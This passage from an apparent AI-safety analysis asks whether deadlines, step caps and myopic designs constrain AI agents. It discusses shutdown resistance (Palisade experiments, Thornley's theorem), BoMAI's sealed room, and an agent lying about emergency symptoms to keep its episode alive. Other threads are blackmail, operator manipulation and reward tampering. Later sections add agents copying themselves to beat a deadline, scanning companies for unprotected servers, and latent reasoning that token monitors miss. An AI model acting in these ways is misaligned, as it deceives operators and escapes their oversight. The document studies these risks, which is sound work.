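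*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) presents a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes part of this precise. Thornley considers an agent that can stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button, press the button itself or leave it alone. Suppose the agent prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button to what it expects if somebody does. Then, under six assumptions, it will reliably act to keep the button from being pressed. One assumption is that interfering with the button doesn't matter to the agent in itself. The broomstick has the required preference at 12:30, but not at 1:01 pm, when both prospects are equally good by its goal.

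Thorstad objects to concluding too quickly that real systems will resist shutdown because self-preservation is a useful subgoal. An agent may have other goals, such as respecting human preferences, that can outweigh the benefit of staying on. This is a fair objection to general predictions, but it doesn't apply to the broomstick, which has only one goal. In experiments by Palisade Research in 2025, some language models got around a shutdown that would have interrupted their task. Thorstad reports that other researchers found that clearer instructions removed this behaviour in three leading models.

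All this assumes that the result is final at the deadline and that the system believes it is. If someone inspects the cauldron at 3 pm and the broomstick's score depends on the inspection, the broomstick has reasons to stay in operation until then, even if its goal has a 1 pm deadline. How the system is scored matters just as much in the most carefully worked-out proposal for a system with a near horizon.

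### BoMAI and the sealed room

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that bring it more of a numerical reward. A capable enough agent might get the most reward by taking control of whatever supplies it, and then neutralizing anyone who could interfere. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that would have no use for power in the outside world. "Myopic" means it gives no weight to anything beyond a short time horizon.

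BoMAI works in episodes of m timesteps. At each timestep it displays a text of limited length, and a human operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses its messages to maximize the expected total reward for the current episode. In an episode of ten timesteps, that total is at most 10. Reward in later episodes does not affect its choices.

The computer is in a sealed room with the operator, and no information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives zero reward for any remaining timesteps. An operator must come in to start the next episode, and starting it locks the door again.

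BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then, all the rewards for the episode are fixed, so gaining power outside cannot raise the total BoMAI is maximizing, even if it can work out exactly how to gain that power.

Without the room, a limit on timesteps would not stop BoMAI from using power in the outside world to increase its reward within the episode. Suppose an episode has only three timesteps, but the operator sits in an ordinary office and can go home between them. BoMAI's first message persuades the operator to start another AI program. Over the next month, that program takes control of the office computer, then enters a reward of 1 at both remaining timesteps. BoMAI has sent no more messages than the limit allows.

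Cohen sees the same danger in AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. In the discussion under his forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), he replies that either debater would have an incentive to get another AI built that would take over the world, replace the judge and declare that debater the winner. A debate has a definite end, but without a closed room, a debater can still influence the outside world in ways that affect the verdict.

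With the room in place, the argument hardly depends on m, because the operator can't act outside until the episode is over, whether it has three timesteps or three thousand. Cohen and colleagues cap the length of an episode only so that it ends eventually. The argument still requires the short horizon, because if BoMAI also valued reward in the next episode, it could benefit from what the operator did outside between the two.

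Each timestep is one message, so m caps the number of actions but barely limits compute. A commenter on Cohen's post pointed out that the algorithm compares every possible sequence of actions, which takes about 2 to the power of m evaluations. With only two possible messages per timestep, 40 timesteps already require about a trillion evaluations.

### What BoMAI can still gain inside the room

BoMAI still has reasons to seek power over the operator, because the operator supplies the reward. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the researcher Wei Dai gives the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI gets more reward by answering no, since a yes would send the operator out of the room and end the rewards. This is self-preservation before a deadline, because BoMAI has no incentive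 to continue after the episode but a strong incentive to keep the episode from ending early.

Cohen accepts that BoMAI aims for answers the operator finds convincing, which may not be true. He thinks people can safely correct this failure by trial and error, for instance by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last answer. The paper also considers blackmail, in which BoMAI demands high reward and threatens to cause damage outside the box. It argues that the operator can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing.

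The number of timesteps matters more here than it did for power outside the room. One commenter thought that if episodes and messages were long enough, the best way to earn reward was more than 90 per cent likely to be hypnotizing the operator or winning them over to some worldview. The commenter suggested limiting the length of both episodes and messages. A cap on messages can make manipulation harder, but it doesn't stop information from leaving the room.

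Wei Dai also worried that a persuaded operator might spread a harmful idea in the outside world. BoMAI would have no reason to seek that result, and Cohen argued that a catastrophe is much less likely to happen by accident than when a superintelligence is aiming for it. This seems right, but BoMAI would also have no reason to avoid the result, just as the broomstick had no reason to avoid causing harm after 1 pm.

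### What the authors assume and prove

BoMAI doesn't start out knowing how its environment works, so it considers many hypotheses, called *world-models*, about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. It plans with the one it currently finds most probable. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and BoMAI learns from the results. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions.

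Cohen and colleagues assume that BoMAI's world-models include the true description of the world, and that the ways of acting it considers for the mentor include the mentor's actual one. Under these assumptions, they prove that the probability of BoMAI handing over to the mentor falls to zero and that, in the limit of many episodes, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better than a human, but they don't prove this.

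Safety is harder to prove, because BoMAI might form a wrong belief about what its reward is. The operator enters a reward, which the computer stores in memory. One world-model takes the reward to be what the operator entered, while another takes it to be whatever the memory finally contains. Under the second model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into doing something outside that later changes the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both world-models fit all the evidence. As with the 3 pm inspection, an agent that believes its score can still change after the episode has a longer horizon than its designers intended.

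The proposed remedy is to penalise memory use. Each world-model may use a fixed number ℓ of memory cells to compute what happens during an episode, and its initial probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, a world-model that needs 20 more cells than another starts out about a million times less probable. A model of the room alone should need less memory than a model of the room and the changing world outside, so the penalty favours world-models in which the outside world stays frozen until the episode ends.

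The safety theorem further assumes that every sufficiently accurate but dangerous world-model uses more memory than the true one. A world-model is dangerous if the episode's rewards in it depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Under these assumptions, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will, from some episode onwards, always plan with a harmless world-model. To test the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at above-median programs on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks, and found that memory use rose with the size of the environment. This is modest support for the assumption, which concerns agents that model the whole world.

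The theorem does not specify the episode after which BoMAI is safe, and any finite number of dangerous episodes could come before it. For this early period, the paper offers only an informal argument that BoMAI should quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Nobody can run the algorithm as written, because it would have to simulate the entire world under a huge number of hypotheses.

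The rule by which BoMAI chooses actions includes its short horizon. Developers of language models can't set a horizon this way, because training shapes what a model pursues. A model trained on short episodes might end up with a goal that extends beyond them, and *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that training could produce a model that only appears to share its developers' goals. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) take a more practical approach, training an agent to optimize only over the short term but with a reward that reflects a far-sighted judgement. They designed the method to keep agents from learning multi-step plans that earn high reward in undesired ways, even when people can't recognize those plans as undesired.

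Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, list myopia among several approaches they have serious concerns about. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They argue that tests are unlikely to reveal such agents' dangerous tendencies. A regulator applying this rule would have to determine how far ahead an agent plans, and could not do so from the length of its runs.

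## Eleven days and dozens of agents: the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

A limit on the length of a run is much easier to enforce than a time horizon in the model's goal, because the operator needs only a clock. How much the limit prevents depends on how many copies of the model work at once. In August 2026, a team of AI agents took eleven days to finish a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that would have taken one agent almost two years to write.

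Fermat's Last Theorem states that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number greater than 2. When n is 2, there are solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. *Formalizing* a proof means writing out every step in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check the logic. This is laborious because a proof written for people skips obvious steps and builds on centuries of earlier results, most of which nobody has formalized. Kevin Buzzard leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize a proof of the theorem. It has funding from 2024 to 2029 but doesn't aim to finish in that period.

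Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, started its successful attempt to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem on 7 August 2026 and had a complete proof on 17 August. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents wrote about six billion output tokens and proved about 30,300 theorems, and that the final proof uses about 29,500 of them. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

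### Proving a theorem before its lemmas

In earlier, failed attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of what the project had already done and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng designed with collaborators at Columbia University.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that when many agents fill gaps in one large proof by editing the same files, they interfere with one another, and each change forces Lean to recompile everything that depends on it. Some projects avoid the conflicts by letting changes into the shared version one at a time, but then the queue becomes the bottleneck.

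Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proof. An agent can prove a theorem by importing other statements, including ones that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call this a *proof-sketch*. It establishes that the theorem is true if the imported statements are, and each unproved statement becomes a separate job that any agent can take without loading the rest of the project. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so a proof that imports the statement still works once the statement is proved. The platform links each statement to the ones it depends on in a graph, which agents used to decide what to prove next.

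Proof-sketches greatly reduce the number of steps that must happen one after another. A theorem depends on lemmas, which depend on further lemmas, and a mathematician working from the bottom up would have to prove each lemma before the results that depend on it. With proof-sketches, only the splitting into lemmas has to happen in order, from the top down. Once the lemmas are stated, agents can prove them and the theorem at the same time.

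At 10 pm on 17 August, the last evening of the run, an agent proved the last open statement. Within seconds the platform marked every statement that depended on it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem and two of the deepest results the theorem relies on, because agents had already written the proofs connecting them.

Agents can also cooperate easily over a posted statement. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as working together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and less well as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

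Working separately reduced the time the agents spent waiting for one another, but it increased the total work because they repeated some of it. When Anthropic later asked Claude to assess the proof, it found that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of material elsewhere, and that one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files.

### One instance and a team under the same limit

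The team wrote six billion tokens in eleven days, an average of about 6,300 per second. One instance writing 100 tokens per second without a pause would need 694 days to write that many. In eleven days it would write 95 million, or 1.6 per cent of the total. An eleven-day limit would therefore have stopped one instance but not the team.

This comparison assumes that one instance would need to write as much as the team did. It would probably need to write less, since it couldn't duplicate the work of other instances. But to meet the limit, it would have to use only a sixty-third of the tokens. Even copying out the finished proof would take too long. The proof has about 10.5 million lines, excluding software-generated boilerplate, and one instance would need 24 days to write them at an assumed 20 tokens per line.

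A compute cap would have applied equally to both cases. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for a slightly newer model than the one used in the August run. At that price, six billion tokens cost $240,000, whether one instance writes them in two years or 63 write them in eleven days.

It would have been hard to choose a time limit that prevented the proof, because the agents' own estimates were far off. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan listed one to three weeks of remaining work on Mazur's theorem, a major ingredient of the proof. They finished it that evening. On the tenth day, an agent took two hours and 16 minutes to complete a step that another agent had expected to take weeks. The step went quickly mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

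OpenAI has since used far more agents on a single mathematical problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the 10,000 agents took 88 hours to solve it. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 100 years of agent time.

### The C compiler and time spent waiting

Parallel agents can also save time when each of them writes little. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, though it relied on an existing compiler for one start-up component.

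The agents read two billion tokens and wrote 140 million. Over two weeks, the team averaged about 116 written tokens per second, or seven per agent. A single instance writing 100 tokens per second could have produced the same amount of text in 16 days, slightly longer than the team took.

Text generation therefore can't have been the main limit on speed. If all 16 agents ran throughout, an average session lasted 2.7 hours and produced 70,000 tokens, which take about 12 minutes to generate at 100 tokens per second. Carlini doesn't break down the rest of the time, but much of it probably went on builds and tests. Claude can't tell the time and, if left alone, "will happily spend hours running tests", so Carlini added an option to run only 1 or 10 per cent of them. Each session also started without memory of the previous one, so the agent had to read up on the project again.

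Doubling the writing speed would have saved about six minutes of an average session. Running more agents in parallel saved far more time, because one agent could write while another waited for its tests. One agent running the same 2,000 sessions one after another would have needed 32 weeks, even though the writing alone would fit into 16 days.

The Fermat agents spent much more of their time writing than the compiler agents did, so the Fermat project would have gained more from faster chips. Anthropic doesn't say exactly how many Fermat agents there were, but if there were 60, each averaged 105 tokens per second, about 15 times the rate of the compiler agents.

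### Amdahl's law

Adding copies speeds up only the part of a task that they can share. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about parallel computers in 1967. Suppose n instances can share a fraction p of the work, and one instance has to do the rest alone. The speed-up over a single instance is then

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If a project needs 100 hours of work and instances can share 95 of them, 19 instances finish the shared part in five hours and the whole project in ten. With 100 instances the project takes 5.95 hours, a speed-up of 16.8, and with 1,000 it takes 5.1 hours, a speed-up of 19.6. No number of instances can bring the total below five hours. Amdahl's law gives the same time as Brent's schedule if the work is 100 hours and the longest chain is five hours.

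The Fermat project was far easier to divide among agents than this. The team was 63 times as fast as one instance writing 100 tokens per second. If each agent wrote at that speed, at most 1.6 per cent of the work had to be done in sequence, because a longer sequence would not have fitted into eleven days.

Dependencies still caused delays. By the ninth day the agents had put in place all sixteen steps of one part of the argument (the Eichler–Shimura congruence), but they all depended on a single result that was still unproved. The same day, agents found that a statement in another branch was false as written and had to correct it before they could finish that branch. Agents usually reviewed one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, which added a step to each chain but caught several false statements early.

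Some of the waiting was for builds, not for language models. A clean build of the finished proof takes five hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores, and adding more agents would not shorten it.

The share of a task that has to be done in order can also change, even when the task itself doesn't. Carlini's 16 agents easily divided up hundreds of separate failing tests, but they got stuck on the Linux kernel, which was one large job. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so having 16 agents didn't help. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, to build most of the kernel's files, and left only a random selection to the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in that selection, so the agents could share the work by looking for different faults.

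People may rely on a time limit because extra copies of an agent have not helped with a task. That limit can stop working as soon as a person or one of the agents finds a better way to divide the task.

Amdahl's law also assumes a task of fixed size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors often take on larger problems instead. Suppose the project above has a ten-hour limit and there is always more work that instances can share. If one instance must work alone for the first five hours, 1,000 instances can do 5,000 hours of work in the remaining five. For a system with an open-ended goal, the serial part delays the use of extra instances but does little to limit what they achieve afterwards.

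### A thousand agents

Large teams spend some of their effort on coordination. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents at building software, using two models, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in score. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that agents stalled as teams grew in experiments where each agent served a different user.

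The number of agents is a poor guide to how much they get done. Chen and colleagues compare two projects that each formalized a textbook. An earlier swarm of 30,000 agents produced 130,000 lines in seven days, while six agents on Prove2Me produced 151,000 lines in 13 days. The books were different and the six agents used newer models, so the smaller group's efficiency can't be attributed entirely to the platform.

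Anthropic tried a much larger team on Fermat's Last Theorem in the autumn. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents produced a formal proof in 28.7 hours. No researcher directed them, and they did not use Prove2Me. One agent led and the other 999 helped. They claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database. They used a third as many output tokens as the August team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

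The second team was about nine times as fast as the first. It needed a third as many tokens and wrote them three times as fast, at about 19,400 tokens per second, or only 19 per agent. If the first team had 60 agents, the second used nearly 17 times as many to triple the writing speed.

The second team also used a newer model and had an easier task. Anthropic gave it a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the August team had already proved. Most of the statements were milestones on the way to the theorem. Agents have to divide a proof into milestones before they can share the rest of the work, so the list probably shortened the longest chain of steps that had to be done in order, as well as reducing the total work.

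Hardware had kept earlier teams small. When the agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Anthropic solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine. A wall-clock limit on the earlier runs would have restricted the work in large part because the shared machine kept the number of agents low.

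### What a clock leaves open to a team

These projects show how much a system could do before a deadline if it had permission to delegate and used its copies for something other than the assigned job. They are not evidence that a system will copy itself to beat a deadline, because Anthropic chose the number of agents in every project and the agents worked on their assigned jobs.

A wall-clock limit doesn't prevent an agent from copying itself, and can make copying more attractive. As discussed in the previous section, acquiring resources helps when a job takes longer than the deadline allows and the resources can be acquired quickly. A 694-day job with an eleven-day deadline meets both conditions if starting another instance takes a minute. The operator may have set the deadline to keep the job small, but the agent can meet it by running many instances at once.

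The work of gaining resources is often easy to split among copies too. Suppose an agent wants computers that don't belong to its operator and checks 10,000 companies for an unprotected server, spending an hour on each. One instance would need more than a year, but a thousand copies dividing the list would need ten hours. The time limit still rules out gaining resources in ways that require a long wait, such as ordering machines that take a month to arrive.

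A team of agents can also keep working even if each agent runs only briefly. Carlini's software started a new session in a fresh container whenever one ended, and the new agent continued from the files and notes that earlier agents had left. A three-hour limit on each session would have interrupted some of the work, but the project could still have run for two weeks. As with Ngo's overseer, only a limit on the whole project would have ended it.

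An agent may need only one command to avoid interference, and almost any time limit allows for that, with or without copies. One of Carlini's agents accidentally shut down the program that ran its own loop, so it evidently had the access to do so. Copies also produce more than people can check before the time is up. Someone who reads five tokens per second would need almost 4,000 colleagues to keep up with the thousand-agent team. Anthropic instead used an automatic classifier to check every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a second system to review the team's actions. It also cut off the agents' internet access, which did more than the time limit to keep them from acquiring anything outside.

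Copies speed up self-improvement less when each stage depends on the one before. If a system trains a better model, which then helps train the next, and each training run takes two days, eleven days allow five generations at most. More copies can't run those generations in parallel, but they may find ways to shorten each run, and they can try many ideas for a single improvement at once. In a project that grew out of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic counted 60 subagents. Two developed the key mathematical ideas, and 30 tried to develop new ones but failed. One instance making those attempts in turn might have run out of time before reaching the ones that worked.

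At 100 tokens per second, each instance can write 95 million tokens in eleven days, so an operator who also limits the number of instances limits the team's total output. The limit has to count copies that the agents start themselves, on any machine they can reach.

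## A puzzle built to take 35 years: serial steps and faster hardware

A limit on time and the number of instances doesn't limit the speed of each instance, which can change after the operator sets the limit. A cap on serial steps avoids this problem because it allows the same number of steps on any machine. But nobody can tell from the cap alone how long those steps will take. A cryptographic puzzle from 1999 shows how wrong even an expert's estimate of that time can be.

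### Eighty trillion squarings

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its first 35 years by sealing a time capsule. Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, supplied a puzzle whose solution would open it. He wanted the puzzle, called LCS35, to take another 35 years to solve.

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the design in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996). They wanted to "send information into the future", for example to keep a bid sealed until an auction closed or a diary sealed for fifty years. They first considered encrypting the message with a fairly short key, which the solver would find by trying every possible key. But a solver with N computers could divide the keys among them and finish N times as fast, so the puzzle needed a calculation that extra computers would not speed up.

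Rivest and colleagues built the puzzle from repeated squaring. The puzzle's creator multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product n. The solver starts with a number such as 2, squares it, divides by n and keeps the remainder, then does the same to the remainder, for t squarings in all. The last remainder unlocks the message. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so adding a second computer doesn't help. Extra circuits can speed up the arithmetic inside each squaring a little, but Rivest and colleagues knew of no way for the solver to skip squarings.

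Anyone who knows p and q can skip ahead. Squaring 2 a total of t times gives 2 raised to the power 2ᵗ, and a theorem of Euler's lets us replace that huge exponent by its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Suppose p is 7 and q is 11, so that n is 77, and the puzzle asks for ten squarings. A solver without the factors works out 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone with the factors notes that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves 4 on division by 6 × 10 = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. (Numbers this small soon repeat, but with large random primes a short cycle is extremely unlikely.)

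When n has 2,000 binary digits, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications however large t is, so Rivest could set the puzzle without spending 35 years on it. A solver could try to find p and q by factoring n, but if the primes are large enough, factoring takes longer than the squaring.

### From 35 years to two months

Rivest explained how he chose t in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. He estimated that a 1999 computer running a Java program could do 3,000 squarings per second, or 94.6 billion in the first year. He assumed that computers would get 22 per cent faster each year until 2012 and 7.5 per cent faster each year after that, which gave a t of about 80 trillion squarings.

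Rivest expected hardware to get much faster when he estimated 35 years, since the puzzle would have taken about 845 years at the 1999 speed. Under his assumptions, a solver who started in 1999 and always used the latest computer would have finished only about an eighth of the work by the end of 2015.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, came across the puzzle in 2015. He ran it on one core of an Intel Core i7-6700, an ordinary desktop processor, and replaced the Java program with a faster free library for arithmetic on large numbers. He found the answer on 15 April 2019. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives his computing time as three and a half years, while Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives three years and three months. Those figures imply 720,000 to 780,000 squarings per second. The speed while the program was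 running must have been slightly higher, since WIRED's *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* (2019) reports interruptions for holidays and power cuts.

A team called Cryptophage, led by the former Intel engineer Simon Peffers, started in mid-March 2019 and finished on 10 May. They used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure for a single job, and an algorithm by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabancı University that shortened the delay between squarings. They completed 80 trillion squarings in two months, or about 15 million per second.

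| Solver | Squarings per second | Time for 80 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer, never upgraded | 3,000 | 845 years |
| Fabrot, one core of a desktop processor | 720,000 to 780,000 | 3.25 to 3.5 years |
| Cryptophage, FPGA | about 15 million | 2 months |

Rivest's assumptions imply a speed of just under 60,000 squarings per second in 2017. Fabrot's desktop computer was about 13 times as fast, and the Cryptophage chip was more than 200 times as fast as the forecast for 2019. Neither solver found a way to do fewer squarings, so the puzzle still took as many steps as it had in 1999, and the forecast was wrong only about how long those steps would take.

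Converting squarings into years is no easier for the replacement puzzle. Rivest set it at 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as the original, and spoke of a target of 50 years. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* puts the expected time at 15 years or more. At Cryptophage's 2019 speed, the puzzle would take about 150 years.

Rivest and colleagues recognized this weakness in 1996 and advised anyone who needed an exact release date to rely on trusted agents, who would publish the keys on schedule. Similarly, an operator who needs an AI task to end by Friday has to set a time limit, even if there is also a cap on steps.

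### What an hour allows in 2026

A language model writing a chain of reasoning resembles the puzzle, because each token depends on the ones before it. Generation speed varies widely. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) says GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times the speed of standard processing, which implies about 54 tokens per second for the standard service. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* lists 78.1 tokens per second for a large Chinese model. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports close to 1,000 for Kimi K2.6.

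Speed can also increase on the same machine. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports 848 tokens per second for a single agent on an Nvidia rack, up from 596 on the same rack about a month earlier.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Longest chain in one hour | Time for a chain of 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 193,000 | 5.2 hours |
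| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 281,000 | 3.6 hours |
| One agent on the Nvidia rack, October | 596 | 2.1 million | 28 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Cerebras | up to 750 | 2.7 million | 22 minutes |
| One agent on the Nvidia rack, November | 848 | 3.1 million | 20 minutes |
| Kimi K2.6, Cerebras | close to 1,000 | 3.6 million | 17 minutes |

GPT-5.6 Sol can't generate a million-token chain within a one-hour limit on the standard service, but it can on the fast one. A cap of 193,000 serial tokens rules out the chain on both. At the rates Rivest assumed, hardware would have taken 13 years to become fourteen times faster in the period of faster growth, and 36 years in the slower period. An OpenAI customer with access to the preview can get the same speedup by switching from the standard service to the fast one.

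As with the puzzle, adding ordinary machines does little to speed up a single chain of steps. Cerebras (2026) explains that a conventional GPU keeps the model's weights on separate memory chips and must repeatedly move them to the processor. Splitting the model across more GPUs divides the work, but the chips must then synchronize after every layer, and past some point synchronizing takes more time than dividing the work saves. Cerebras instead makes a whole silicon wafer into one chip and stores the weights next to the circuits that use them. It says it serves the same model with the same weights and precision, so the extra speed doesn't come from substituting a weaker model.

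Whole tasks speed up less than the writing does. Cerebras found that the fast service finished a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times as quickly as the standard one, and hard exam questions 6.9 times as quickly. If the writing ran 14 times as fast, the 5.6 figure implies that about 12 per cent of the original time on the professional tasks went on things the chip couldn't speed up, presumably mostly tools. Even infinitely fast writing would then make those tasks less than nine times as fast. Faster hardware therefore weakens an hour limit somewhat less than the table suggests if the agent spends a lot of time waiting for tools.

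However, tokens are a less exact unit than squarings. Part of Kimi K2.6's speed comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model therefore makes fewer sequential passes than the number of tokens it writes. A token cap still holds, but it somewhat overstates the depth of the large model's computation.

### Problems that need a long chain

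A cap on serial steps only rules out tasks that need many of them. In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed the serial scaling hypothesis, which holds that many important tasks do. They argue that progress in reasoning, decision-making and predicting how physical systems develop requires more sequential computation, not just more parallel computation.

Their definition comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A problem is *parallel* if a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it, with the number of gates growing as a polynomial in the size of the input and the depth growing much more slowly, as a power of the logarithm of that size. A problem that no such circuit can solve is *inherently serial*. Complexity theorists widely believe, and Liu and colleagues assume, that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions are inherently serial.

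One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules give each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Nobody knows a general way to find the thousandth row much faster than working out the 999 before it. Predicting the motion of many colliding balls is similar, since each collision depends on earlier ones.

The evidence from language models is more modest. Liu and colleagues point to data from four sets of maths problems, where longer chains of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote among shorter chains that used the same total number of tokens. On a set of science questions, adding votes stopped helping, while lengthening the chains still helped. These results count against voting in particular, which is a crude way to use copies of a model because the copies never exchange results.

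The Fermat agents did share their results, and at most a small fraction of their work had to happen in sequence, although Liu and colleagues expect mathematical question answering to be inherently serial. They mention an exception that may partly explain this. A system can guess a whole chain of intermediate results at once and check all the links in parallel. This is usually impractical because the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. With two possibilities at each step, there are about a million possible chains of 20 steps and about a trillion of 40 steps. But mathematicians had already published the route to Fermat's Last Theorem, so the agents had good guesses for many of the intermediate statements.

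Knowing the route helps in the same way as knowing p and q. The number of serial steps a task needs depends on what the system already knows, so a cap that stops one model from finishing a task may still let a better-informed one finish it.

### Steps that a model doesn't write down

Counting output tokens also misses the computation inside the model before each token appears. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this computation by its *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of operations a model can carry out without passing through something people can read, such as a written token.

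To calculate it, they break the model down into operations that each combine at most two numbers, then look for the longest path through them. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums added together. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they found upper bounds ranging from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. These bounds are for the longest text each model can handle, but length has little effect, and doubling the text adds only eight steps in the smallest model.

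A chain of reasoning longer than this has to pass through written text, which a person or a monitoring program can read. Multiplying the number of sequential operations per token by the number of tokens gives a limit on the whole chain. If an operator caps the largest Gemma 3 model at 1,000 output tokens, the model can do at most 11,662 sequential operations between one readable token and the next, and at most about 11.7 million sequential operations overall.

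Both limits fail for a model that reasons without writing. In *latent reasoning*, the model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of choosing a token. With 10,000 such steps, a model as deep as the largest Gemma 3 could carry out an opaque chain of about 117 million operations, and software that counts only tokens would not detect any of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also conclude that a model's architecture sets no limit on opaque depth if the model saves internal numbers from one query and keeps working with them in the next.

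A model's opaque depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of it in up to 48 passes. Each pass sends both tokens and internal numbers to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that its opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model if the information sent between passes is unreadable, and 1.1 times if it is readable. They then replaced the internal numbers with the eight likeliest tokens at each position and found no loss of performance. This supports the lower figure, though they caution that it may not apply to models trained differently.

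Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that developers can apply before training. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it from material people can understand and still uses the same vocabulary in roughly the same way. Under this rule, no open-source model that reasons in text has an opaque depth above 17,000 steps. Larger models are not much deeper, because depth grows mainly with the number of layers. Doubling the width of a standard model adds about four steps per layer.

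Developers publish much less about closed models. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, but the cause is unclear.

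Written reasoning can be unintelligible even when opaque depth is low. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count written reasoning as readable even if training has garbled it, because nobody can predict garbling from the design. Their measure shows how much of a long chain must appear in writing, but somebody still has to check whether the writing makes sense.

### What a cap on serial steps stops

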